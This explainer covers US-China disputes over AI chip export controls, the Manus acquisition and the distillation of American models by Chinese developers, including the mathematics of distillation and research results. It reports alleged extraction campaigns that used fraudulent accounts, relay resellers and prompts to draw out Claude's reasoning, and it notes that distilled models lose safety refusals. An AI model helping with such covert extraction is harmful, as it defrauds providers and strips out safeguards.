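# Technology-transfer disputes in AI: model distillation, foreign acquisitions and export controls

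## What is transferred, and how the disputes began

Technology-transfer disputes in artificial intelligence are disagreements over who may obtain advanced AI technology from whom, and how. The main parties are the governments of the United States and China. The US government limits sales of advanced computer chips to Chinese companies and accuses some of those companies of training their AI models on the answers of American models, a practice known as distillation. The Chinese government objects to the chip rules and defends distillation as a standard technique. In 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have also accused Chinese rivals of distillation, while the chip designer Nvidia sells chips that the US rules restrict.

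### How developers make and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most of the models in dispute are language models, which take in text and produce more text, such as an answer, a translation or working computer code. Such a model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine what the model produces for any given input.

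To prepare training data, developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. In the long first stage of training, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. A program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve later predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the field by independent experts, this stage generally takes large amounts of data and compute, which makes it especially sensitive to policies that limit access to either. Compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, comes from many thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre.

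A second round of training, called fine-tuning, makes the raw model useful with a much smaller set of chosen examples. Some fine-tuning methods need a lot of human labour because people have to write or label those examples. A stronger model can often supply them instead through distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher.

A trained model's weights are stored as a file. The data centre that produced them may have cost billions of dollars, but anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Most American developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on computers they control, and sell access to the models.

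Developers sell access to their models in two main ways. A subscription lets a person or an office use a chatbot or a coding tool for a monthly fee. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers automatically. API providers usually bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Cloud companies and other intermediaries also resell API access, so the developer may not deal with the final user. In either case, the developer can watch for abuse, change the model quickly or close an account.

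The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and usually modify. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide for such developers, warns that choices made in training "cannot be revised after release" and that versions of the model are hard to trace as they spread. Customers still like these models, often because they are cheap. American companies are increasingly choosing the Kimi models of Moonshot, a Beijing developer, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

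### What can cross a border

**Chips** are the most tangible item, and export controls govern them. These rules require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how may go to certain places, users or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them. The licence requirement for advanced chips depends on the buyer as well as the destination. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to ship these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go elsewhere.

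**Rented compute** lets a company use chips it never imports. A developer in Beijing can pay for time in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and receive finished weights in return, an arrangement known as remote access. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not cover it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it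 loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

**Model outputs** are the text, code and sometimes reasoning steps that a model produces. Providers restrict how outputs are used through their terms of use, which are a private contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competitor without permission, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and legal in itself, but it is unauthorised when a provider's terms forbid it or the provider tries to block it.

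**Weights** can cross a border in a download or on a disk. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have established worldwide licensing for advanced chips and export controls on the weights of certain models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and in November 2026 BIS removed the export category for model weights from the regulations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Developers now protect closed weights mostly through their own security, backed by trade-secret law. In 2024, for example, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

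The buyer of a **company** gets its code, customers and unfinished ideas all at once, along with the staff who know how everything fits together, provided they stay. Such a purchase may be subject to inbound investment review, a government's power to examine and block foreign purchases of companies under its jurisdiction. In the Manus case, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, gave the order.

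**Money** moves in the other direction, from investor to startup, and may be subject to an outbound investment restriction, which limits where a country's own investors may put their money abroad. The United States has such limits on investment in Chinese AI companies. They matter because young AI companies often look for capital overseas. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports, for example, that the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus in May 2025.

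### Why outputs and companies are harder to control than chips

Chips are physical objects that officials can track. Few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones, each shipment has a seller and a stated destination, and an official can visit the building where the chips are meant to be and count them. Smugglers still get around these checks. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But investigators were able to ask Nvidia for its sales records and inspect Megaspeed's sites in person, according to ABC News.

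There is no shipment to inspect when what is transferred is a model's output. Providers sell access to the public, and a request from someone collecting training data can look just like one from an ordinary programmer. A developer can refuse customers from China, but it sees only an account and a payment method, which may belong to somebody else. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described the workarounds in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers, buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and use "transfer stations", which are resellers that relay requests to an American model and hide who sent them.

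An output can also be reused indefinitely, even after the account used to obtain it is closed. A former engineer at the Chinese technology group Alibaba told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use from one expensive query, since the American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team keeps the answer for training.

Companies pose a different difficulty because investment rules depend on nationality, which a company can change by re-registering. Manus is the standard example. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Incorporating in Singapore let the business get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to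 China Money Network. Manus was legally Singaporean when Meta then bought it.

Governments can respond by looking beyond where a company is registered. BIS considers where a chip buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the NDRC claimed authority over the sale of Manus, a Singapore company. Under this approach, two governments can claim jurisdiction over the same company, or a founder can satisfy one government and break the other's rules. A government may also act late. Meta had owned Manus for months when the Chinese order came, and the two companies had already begun to share data and systems.

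### Chronology

American chip controls came first, and the open quarrels over outputs and company purchases followed.

- October 2022: BIS imposed licensing requirements on exports of advanced chips to the whole of China.
- October 2023: BIS widened the controls to close what it regarded as loopholes, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that month.
- 2024: Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to the Chinese developer DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.
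- 15 January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted.
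- 29 December 2025: Meta bought Manus, for more than $2 billion according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China to case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- February 2026: OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as The Next Web reported.
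- 22 April 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions over model extraction, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.
- 23 April 2026: Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused mainly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo to federal agencies.
- By early May 2026: The NDRC ordered Meta to undo the Manus purchase.
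- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that its licence rule for companies with Chinese parents applies wherever the chips are going.
- June 2026: Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, reported Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*.
- July 2026: US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu.
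- July 2026: The Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions "on the table", as Axios reported.
- 11 August 2026: Manus announced its return to independence, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) described as a rare unwinding of a cross-border technology deal.
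- 8 September 2026: The NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in their advisory on distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.
- 16 November 2026: BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 17 November 2026: China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

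## How one model is trained on another's outputs

The distillation that the US government now complains about began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Google's most accurate systems were very large neural networks, or groups of networks that averaged their predictions, and both cost too much to run for large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed a group of models into one small model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean of Google generalised the method and called it distillation.

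### Copying the teacher's probabilities

An image classifier gives every possible label a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In ordinary training, the network learns from the correct label alone. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong labels are informative too. For a photo of a BMW, the network may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it gives "carrot". A second network (the student) trained to reproduce these proportions learns how the first (the teacher) generalises, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

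Some of these probabilities are so small (one in a million, say) that they barely affect training. The fix is a setting called temperature, T. The developer divides each score z by T before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible answers scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the first answer is correct:

| Answer | Teacher's score | Correct label | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
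|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

(The T = 1 column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The order of the answers stays the same, but the two wrong answers together have a third of the probability at temperature 2, up from about an eighth at temperature 1.

The student then trains on the teacher's probabilities and, where the developer has them, the correct labels:

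loss = a · T² · H(p, q) + b · H(correct label, q at T = 1)

p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The constants a and b weight the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with b considerably lower than a. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on training by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

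A student that starts out giving each answer a probability of one third has a cross-entropy with the teacher of 1.10 at temperature 2. Training can bring that down to 0.83, the value when their probabilities match exactly. Each training step changes an answer's score in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. The first step therefore raises A's score (a gap of 0.33) and lowers C's (0.24) more than B's (0.09). Training on the correct label alone would lower B's and C's scores equally.

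Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although its only information about 3s during training came from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

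A language model makes this kind of prediction for every token it writes, so a developer can distil it token by token. This requires the teacher's full list of probabilities at each position and a student that splits text into the same tokens. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can compute the probabilities. Developers of closed models usually give outsiders neither the weights nor the full probabilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that this is true of the strongest teachers for web-browsing agents.

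### When the developer sees only text

Training on a teacher's text alone is called black-box distillation (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*). The text carries much less information than the probabilities. In the example above, a customer who asked the question once would most likely get only answer A. To find out that B is about seven times as likely as C, the customer would have to ask hundreds of times and pay each time. Even repeated asking doesn't work for long answers, because there are far too many possible texts to sample. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) also notes that sampled answers approximate the teacher's distribution but often miss parts of it.

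The usual method is plain fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. The loss is the sum of −ln q over the teacher's tokens, where q is the probability the student gave each one. As *SODA* (2026) describes it, the loss covers only the answer, not the prompt. Developers often select answers by rejection sampling, which means asking for solutions and keeping those that pass a check. For a maths problem, the check can simply compare the final answer with a known one.

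One Chinese project shows the scale on which a university can do this. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, according to AsiaOne. That gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. (Parameters are the weights, and engineers give a model's size by counting them, so this is a 72B model.)

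Answers are more useful for training when they come with the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before it answers. *HEAL* (2026) sums the loss over the tokens of both the trace and the answer, so the student has to learn the steps as well as the result. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training with and without traces on a 3B Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. Training on traces from Gemini, Claude and GPT models raised the score to between 52% and 55%. The low starting score suggests that the model was failing even to answer in the expected form, so some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone, and traces added between one and five points.

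Many providers hide their models' reasoning traces or show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* reports that a student model still learns from summaries, though less than from full traces. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes another way to train a student without the hidden reasoning. The visible record of a frontier model's work is turned into extra information that the student receives only during training. The results compare well with those of standard methods that use the full reasoning, but the experiments only cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this works for a large student.

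Developers also distil agents, which are models that work through a task by using tools such as a file editor. Each training example records a whole task, including every command and its result. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,308 programming tasks built from real Python projects, with fixes that the projects' own tests could confirm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini attempted tasks from this set, taking up to 40 steps on each. The researchers kept 3,693 of the 8,454 recorded runs, including some in which a test failed at first and the model then repaired the code. After fine-tuning on these runs, a 14B Qwen model scored 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 4.0%. A 7B model's score rose from 1.8% to 17.4%. The fine-tuning used just eight Nvidia A100 chips.

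The teacher in such work need not be American or closed. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses recordings from two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6.

In all these methods the student copies the teacher's text. A teacher can also grade the student in reinforcement learning, where the student writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The advantage is that the student practises on its own mistakes, which never appear in the teacher's text. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several ways to get a score from text, including asking the teacher for one directly and using a rubric written for each prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-5.6 writes one rubric for school maths and another for competition maths, and a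 judge model uses them to mark attempts from 1 to 10.

Chi and colleagues train the student without having the teacher score its answers. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a second network, the discriminator, to score the teacher's answers above the student's. Its loss is −ln σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where D is the score and σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The student trains to raise its own score while the discriminator keeps retraining. With GPT-4o as judge, a 14B Qwen model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain fine-tuning on the same answers and 52.1 with the discriminator. The last score roughly matched GPT-5-Chat's 51.7, but the judge put only 1.7 points between the teacher and the untrained student, so this scale is a poor measure of how far apart the two are on hard problems. Retraining the discriminator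 was essential. When the researchers froze it, the student found that longer answers scored higher, and its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps.

### Distilling one's own model and distilling a rival's

Although Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distillation attacks, it calls distillation itself legitimate and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company that distils its own model has the teacher's weights, so it can use the full probabilities and the unedited reasoning traces. It also knows what data the teacher was trained on, and no outside provider can cut off its access.

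A rival usually lacks the provider's permission and sees only what the provider shows its customers. It can get some of what is withheld by prompting the model for it. Anthropic alleges, for example, that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. It also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Developers with access to a teacher model's weights sometimes use the same method as outsiders who have only its text. When DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models, it had R1's weights but still chose plain fine-tuning on 800,000 samples that R1 had generated. An outsider with enough R1 text could have done the same. The two cases differ mostly in permission, cost and how much of the teacher's output the developer can see.

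### What a student gains

Early results suggested that a model trained on another's outputs mostly learns its style rather than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly public ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters judged about 70% of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia topics, the 13B model's score fell from 20 before fine-tuning to 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model did become closer to ChatGPT in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after it.

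The same study found that narrow imitation worked, although broad imitation did not. When the researchers replaced the general conversations with 6,000 generated questions and answers in the style of the test, the 13B model's score rose to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a weak developer would do better to build a stronger base model (the model after pre-training) than to collect more of ChatGPT's answers. They had tried only simple fine-tuning, however, and warned that reinforcement learning with the teacher's help might do better.

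Both base models and training data have since improved, and the 2023 verdict no longer holds for reasoning. The clearest evidence is a comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained one 32B Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems. It fine-tuned another on R1's samples, with no reinforcement learning at all. These are the percentages each got right on the first try:

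| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model won every comparison and came fairly close to its teacher, R1, which is about twenty times its size. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. But the comparison favors distillation by leaving out the cost of R1, which had to be trained first, largely by reinforcement learning.

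Much smaller sets of examples can work too. *s1* (2025) selects 1,000 of 59,000 reasoning problems, with traces from Google's Gemini, and *LIMO* (2025) uses 817 examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) attributes large gains in mathematics to sets of about this size, and finds that difficult problems with varied reasoning are the most effective for training. A thousand worked solutions cannot contain much mathematics. The most likely explanation is that the student model had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and learned from the traces how to use it.

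Some of the excitement over s1 was about test-time scaling, the pattern in which its accuracy rose as it wrote longer reasoning. This pattern had little to do with distillation. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) also finds it in undistilled models, and attributes most or all of it to experimenters cutting the reasoning short, which lowers the scores for short reasoning.

One way to test whether a student model learns anything new, or only gets better at what it could already do, is to let it try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applies this test to a 7B model distilled from R1. The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model however many tries both had, whereas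 models trained by reinforcement learning remained within the base model's range. By this measure, distillation added ways of reasoning that the student had lacked.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separates reasoning from knowledge more cleanly by using tables of random digits as facts, since no model could have seen them before. The student models memorised 20 tables and could use them in a simple chain of calculations. One teacher had also learned five more tables. Another had learned no extra tables but could do branching calculations, in which the model must keep one result while computing another. The students were then trained on their own attempts, with a teacher supplying its probabilities for every token.

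On average across four student models, the skill transferred but most of the facts did not. Students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems whose branching patterns were new to them, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with extra tables answered only 13.1% of single questions about those tables and 0.5% of chained questions. The pattern was similar on real tests, with a gain of 6.5 percentage points in competition maths and none in recalling recent facts.

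Facts transferred poorly because Tang and Yang's student models minimised the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), which weights each possible token by the student's own probability q. If the student gives the right answer almost no probability, that answer adds little to the sum. Switching to the forward divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which weights tokens by the teacher's probability p, restored much of the transfer.

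Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is a sampled form of the forward version, so a rival with only API access can transfer facts as well as skills to its own model, but only the facts it thinks to ask about. This is consistent with the 2023 result, in which 6,000 targeted questions improved factual recall more than a far larger set of general conversations.

### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

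The strongest model available is often not the best one to distil from. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments with teachers of up to 7.75 billion parameters, in which improving the teacher helped the student only until the teacher's predictions became too complicated for the student to match. Further improvement then made the student worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher depends on the student's training budget, and that these measurements come from pre-training, so they may not carry over exactly to fine-tuning.

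Small models can also learn less from long reasoning traces and large teachers than from simpler material, according to *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), which suggests that gaps in their subject knowledge are part of the reason. Models that already specialise in maths have less difficulty. Even a correct trace can be of no use to a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing for this by showing the student the first part of a correct solution and checking whether it can complete it.

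Training on reasoning traces also takes more compute. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports that traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so a developer could use the same compute to train a larger model on short answers. The paper found that traces were worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and for student models with at least 7 billion parameters. Even then, a mixture with 25% to 50% traces gave most of the benefit.

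Distilled students can also be brittle. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that their performance drops more than their teachers' does when a question changes form. For example, a model that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 may fail the same problem in reverse. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning on problems that take people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The average correlation for models distilled from it was 0.34, which suggests that they had learned to write long reasoning without learning when a problem calls for it.

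Students may also learn traits that nobody meant to teach them. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes started talking about cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect is more a property of LoRA than of distillation in general.

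A student model can gain some of what a teacher offers without training. *D-Skill* (2026) has a capable model compare the teacher's and the student's attempts at the same tasks, then write instructions for the student to read before it starts. On spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles, the instructions closed 75% to 95% of the performance gap between student and teacher. They could not give the student abilities it lacked, such as deeper calculation.

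DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion after its own experiments. It called distillation economical and effective, but judged that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

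## The American case that unauthorised distillation is theft

American critics of Chinese AI companies mostly accept distillation as an ordinary way to build a model, but they object to companies doing it without permission and under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model without authorisation. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, makes the same distinction in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

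Politicians use blunter words. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, called the practice "theft of U.S. intellectual property", according to WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called it part of a Chinese Communist Party playbook of "steal, copy, and kill" (Taipei Times, 2026). Think tanks now use the same language, as in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

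### Why they call it theft

The complaint starts with lost revenue. An American developer spends billions of dollars on training and tries to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees, which works only while rivals can't offer the same abilities cheaply. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that a Chinese developer that extracts those abilities and publishes the weights is subsidising the world's AI users at the American developer's expense. The News reported that OpenAI's term for this is "free-ride".

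Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers do rely on the outputs. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release date for its GLM-5.5 model. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become increasingly effective. That is one anonymous source, but a delay for that reason would be odd if Z.AI could easily make equally good training data itself.

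The stronger argument for calling unauthorised distillation "theft" concerns how Chinese companies gained access to the models, since free-riding alone would not justify the word. Many people would say that a customer who paid for API access and ignored the terms of use had only broken a contract. Anthropic, however, does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It says Chinese developers reached Claude through resellers that opened thousands of accounts with false identities, and that some of these resellers used stolen payment cards or other businesses' API credentials. If so, the people whose cards and credentials were stolen are victims, whether or not distillation itself is wrong. Even Just Security, which favours sanctions, calls it an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets.

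The American case also involves the chip controls, which are meant to preserve an American lead in compute. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of American chips without buying any, because those chips trained Claude and produced the answers.

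Anthropic adds that people wrongly take the fast improvement of Chinese models as evidence that the chip controls have failed, when much of that improvement came from American models. It also says that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. This is probably true of the biggest campaigns, though SWE-Next fine-tuned a capable programming model on just eight Nvidia A100s. Anthropic's argument is also hard to disprove, because Anthropic can attribute fast Chinese progress to distillation and slow progress to the controls.

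The remaining arguments are about danger. American developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic say that a student model picks up the teacher's abilities without these refusals. This is plausible, because someone collecting Claude's answers to programming problems will see few refusals and will probably throw out the ones they do see. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model, including the Chinese armed forces and police.

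Just Security argues that technical defences can't remove the incentive to distil, because a company caught doing it loses little more than some accounts. It proposes three stages of pressure. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. A presidential order would then restrict their access to American cloud computing and sanction the individuals and resellers involved. If that failed, the government would impose full blocking sanctions on the companies.

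Z.AI's case is a discouraging precedent for the first stage. BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic says the company later ran a distillation campaign against Claude, in June and July 2026.

### The accusations from February to September 2026

OpenAI sent its memo to the House China committee on 12 February. According to Just Security, OpenAI said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and had got round its restrictions by using outside services that hid where requests came from. OpenAI said the attempts were continuing, with new methods of concealment, as Defense One (2026) reported. It also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored topics such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. The committee had already found, in its own 2025 report, that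 it was "highly likely that DeepSeek used unlawful model distillation techniques" to make R1. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted that finding in testimony to the committee in April.

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February. Of the more than 16 million exchanges it reported, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1%. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same actors. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

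Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the switch alone is weak evidence. The campaign's timing is stronger evidence because it matched MiniMax's public product plans.

The White House made its case on 23 April in a memo to federal agencies known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of prompts designed to expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. He also accused foreign developers of deliberately removing security measures from the models they made. But he named no company, and he conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full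 performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. He worried that they could look just as good on selected benchmarks for a fraction of the price.

NSTM-4 told agencies to share intelligence with AI developers, help them build defences and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposed no sanctions, as The Next Web noted. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill that cleared committee the day before, would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security.

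On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about a much larger campaign. According to The Standard, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic also wrote that distillation was helping China catch up with Mythos Preview, a model the company had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

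Anthropic's September threat report raised the numbers again and brought in more companies:

| Company | February disclosure | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | – | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | no figure |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
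| Z.AI | – | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

A seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' work, which goes well beyond distillation. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. If this is right, people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending company documents and passwords to an American one.

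In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They named Gemini and Grok as targets alongside Claude and GPT, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless.

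### What the counts measure

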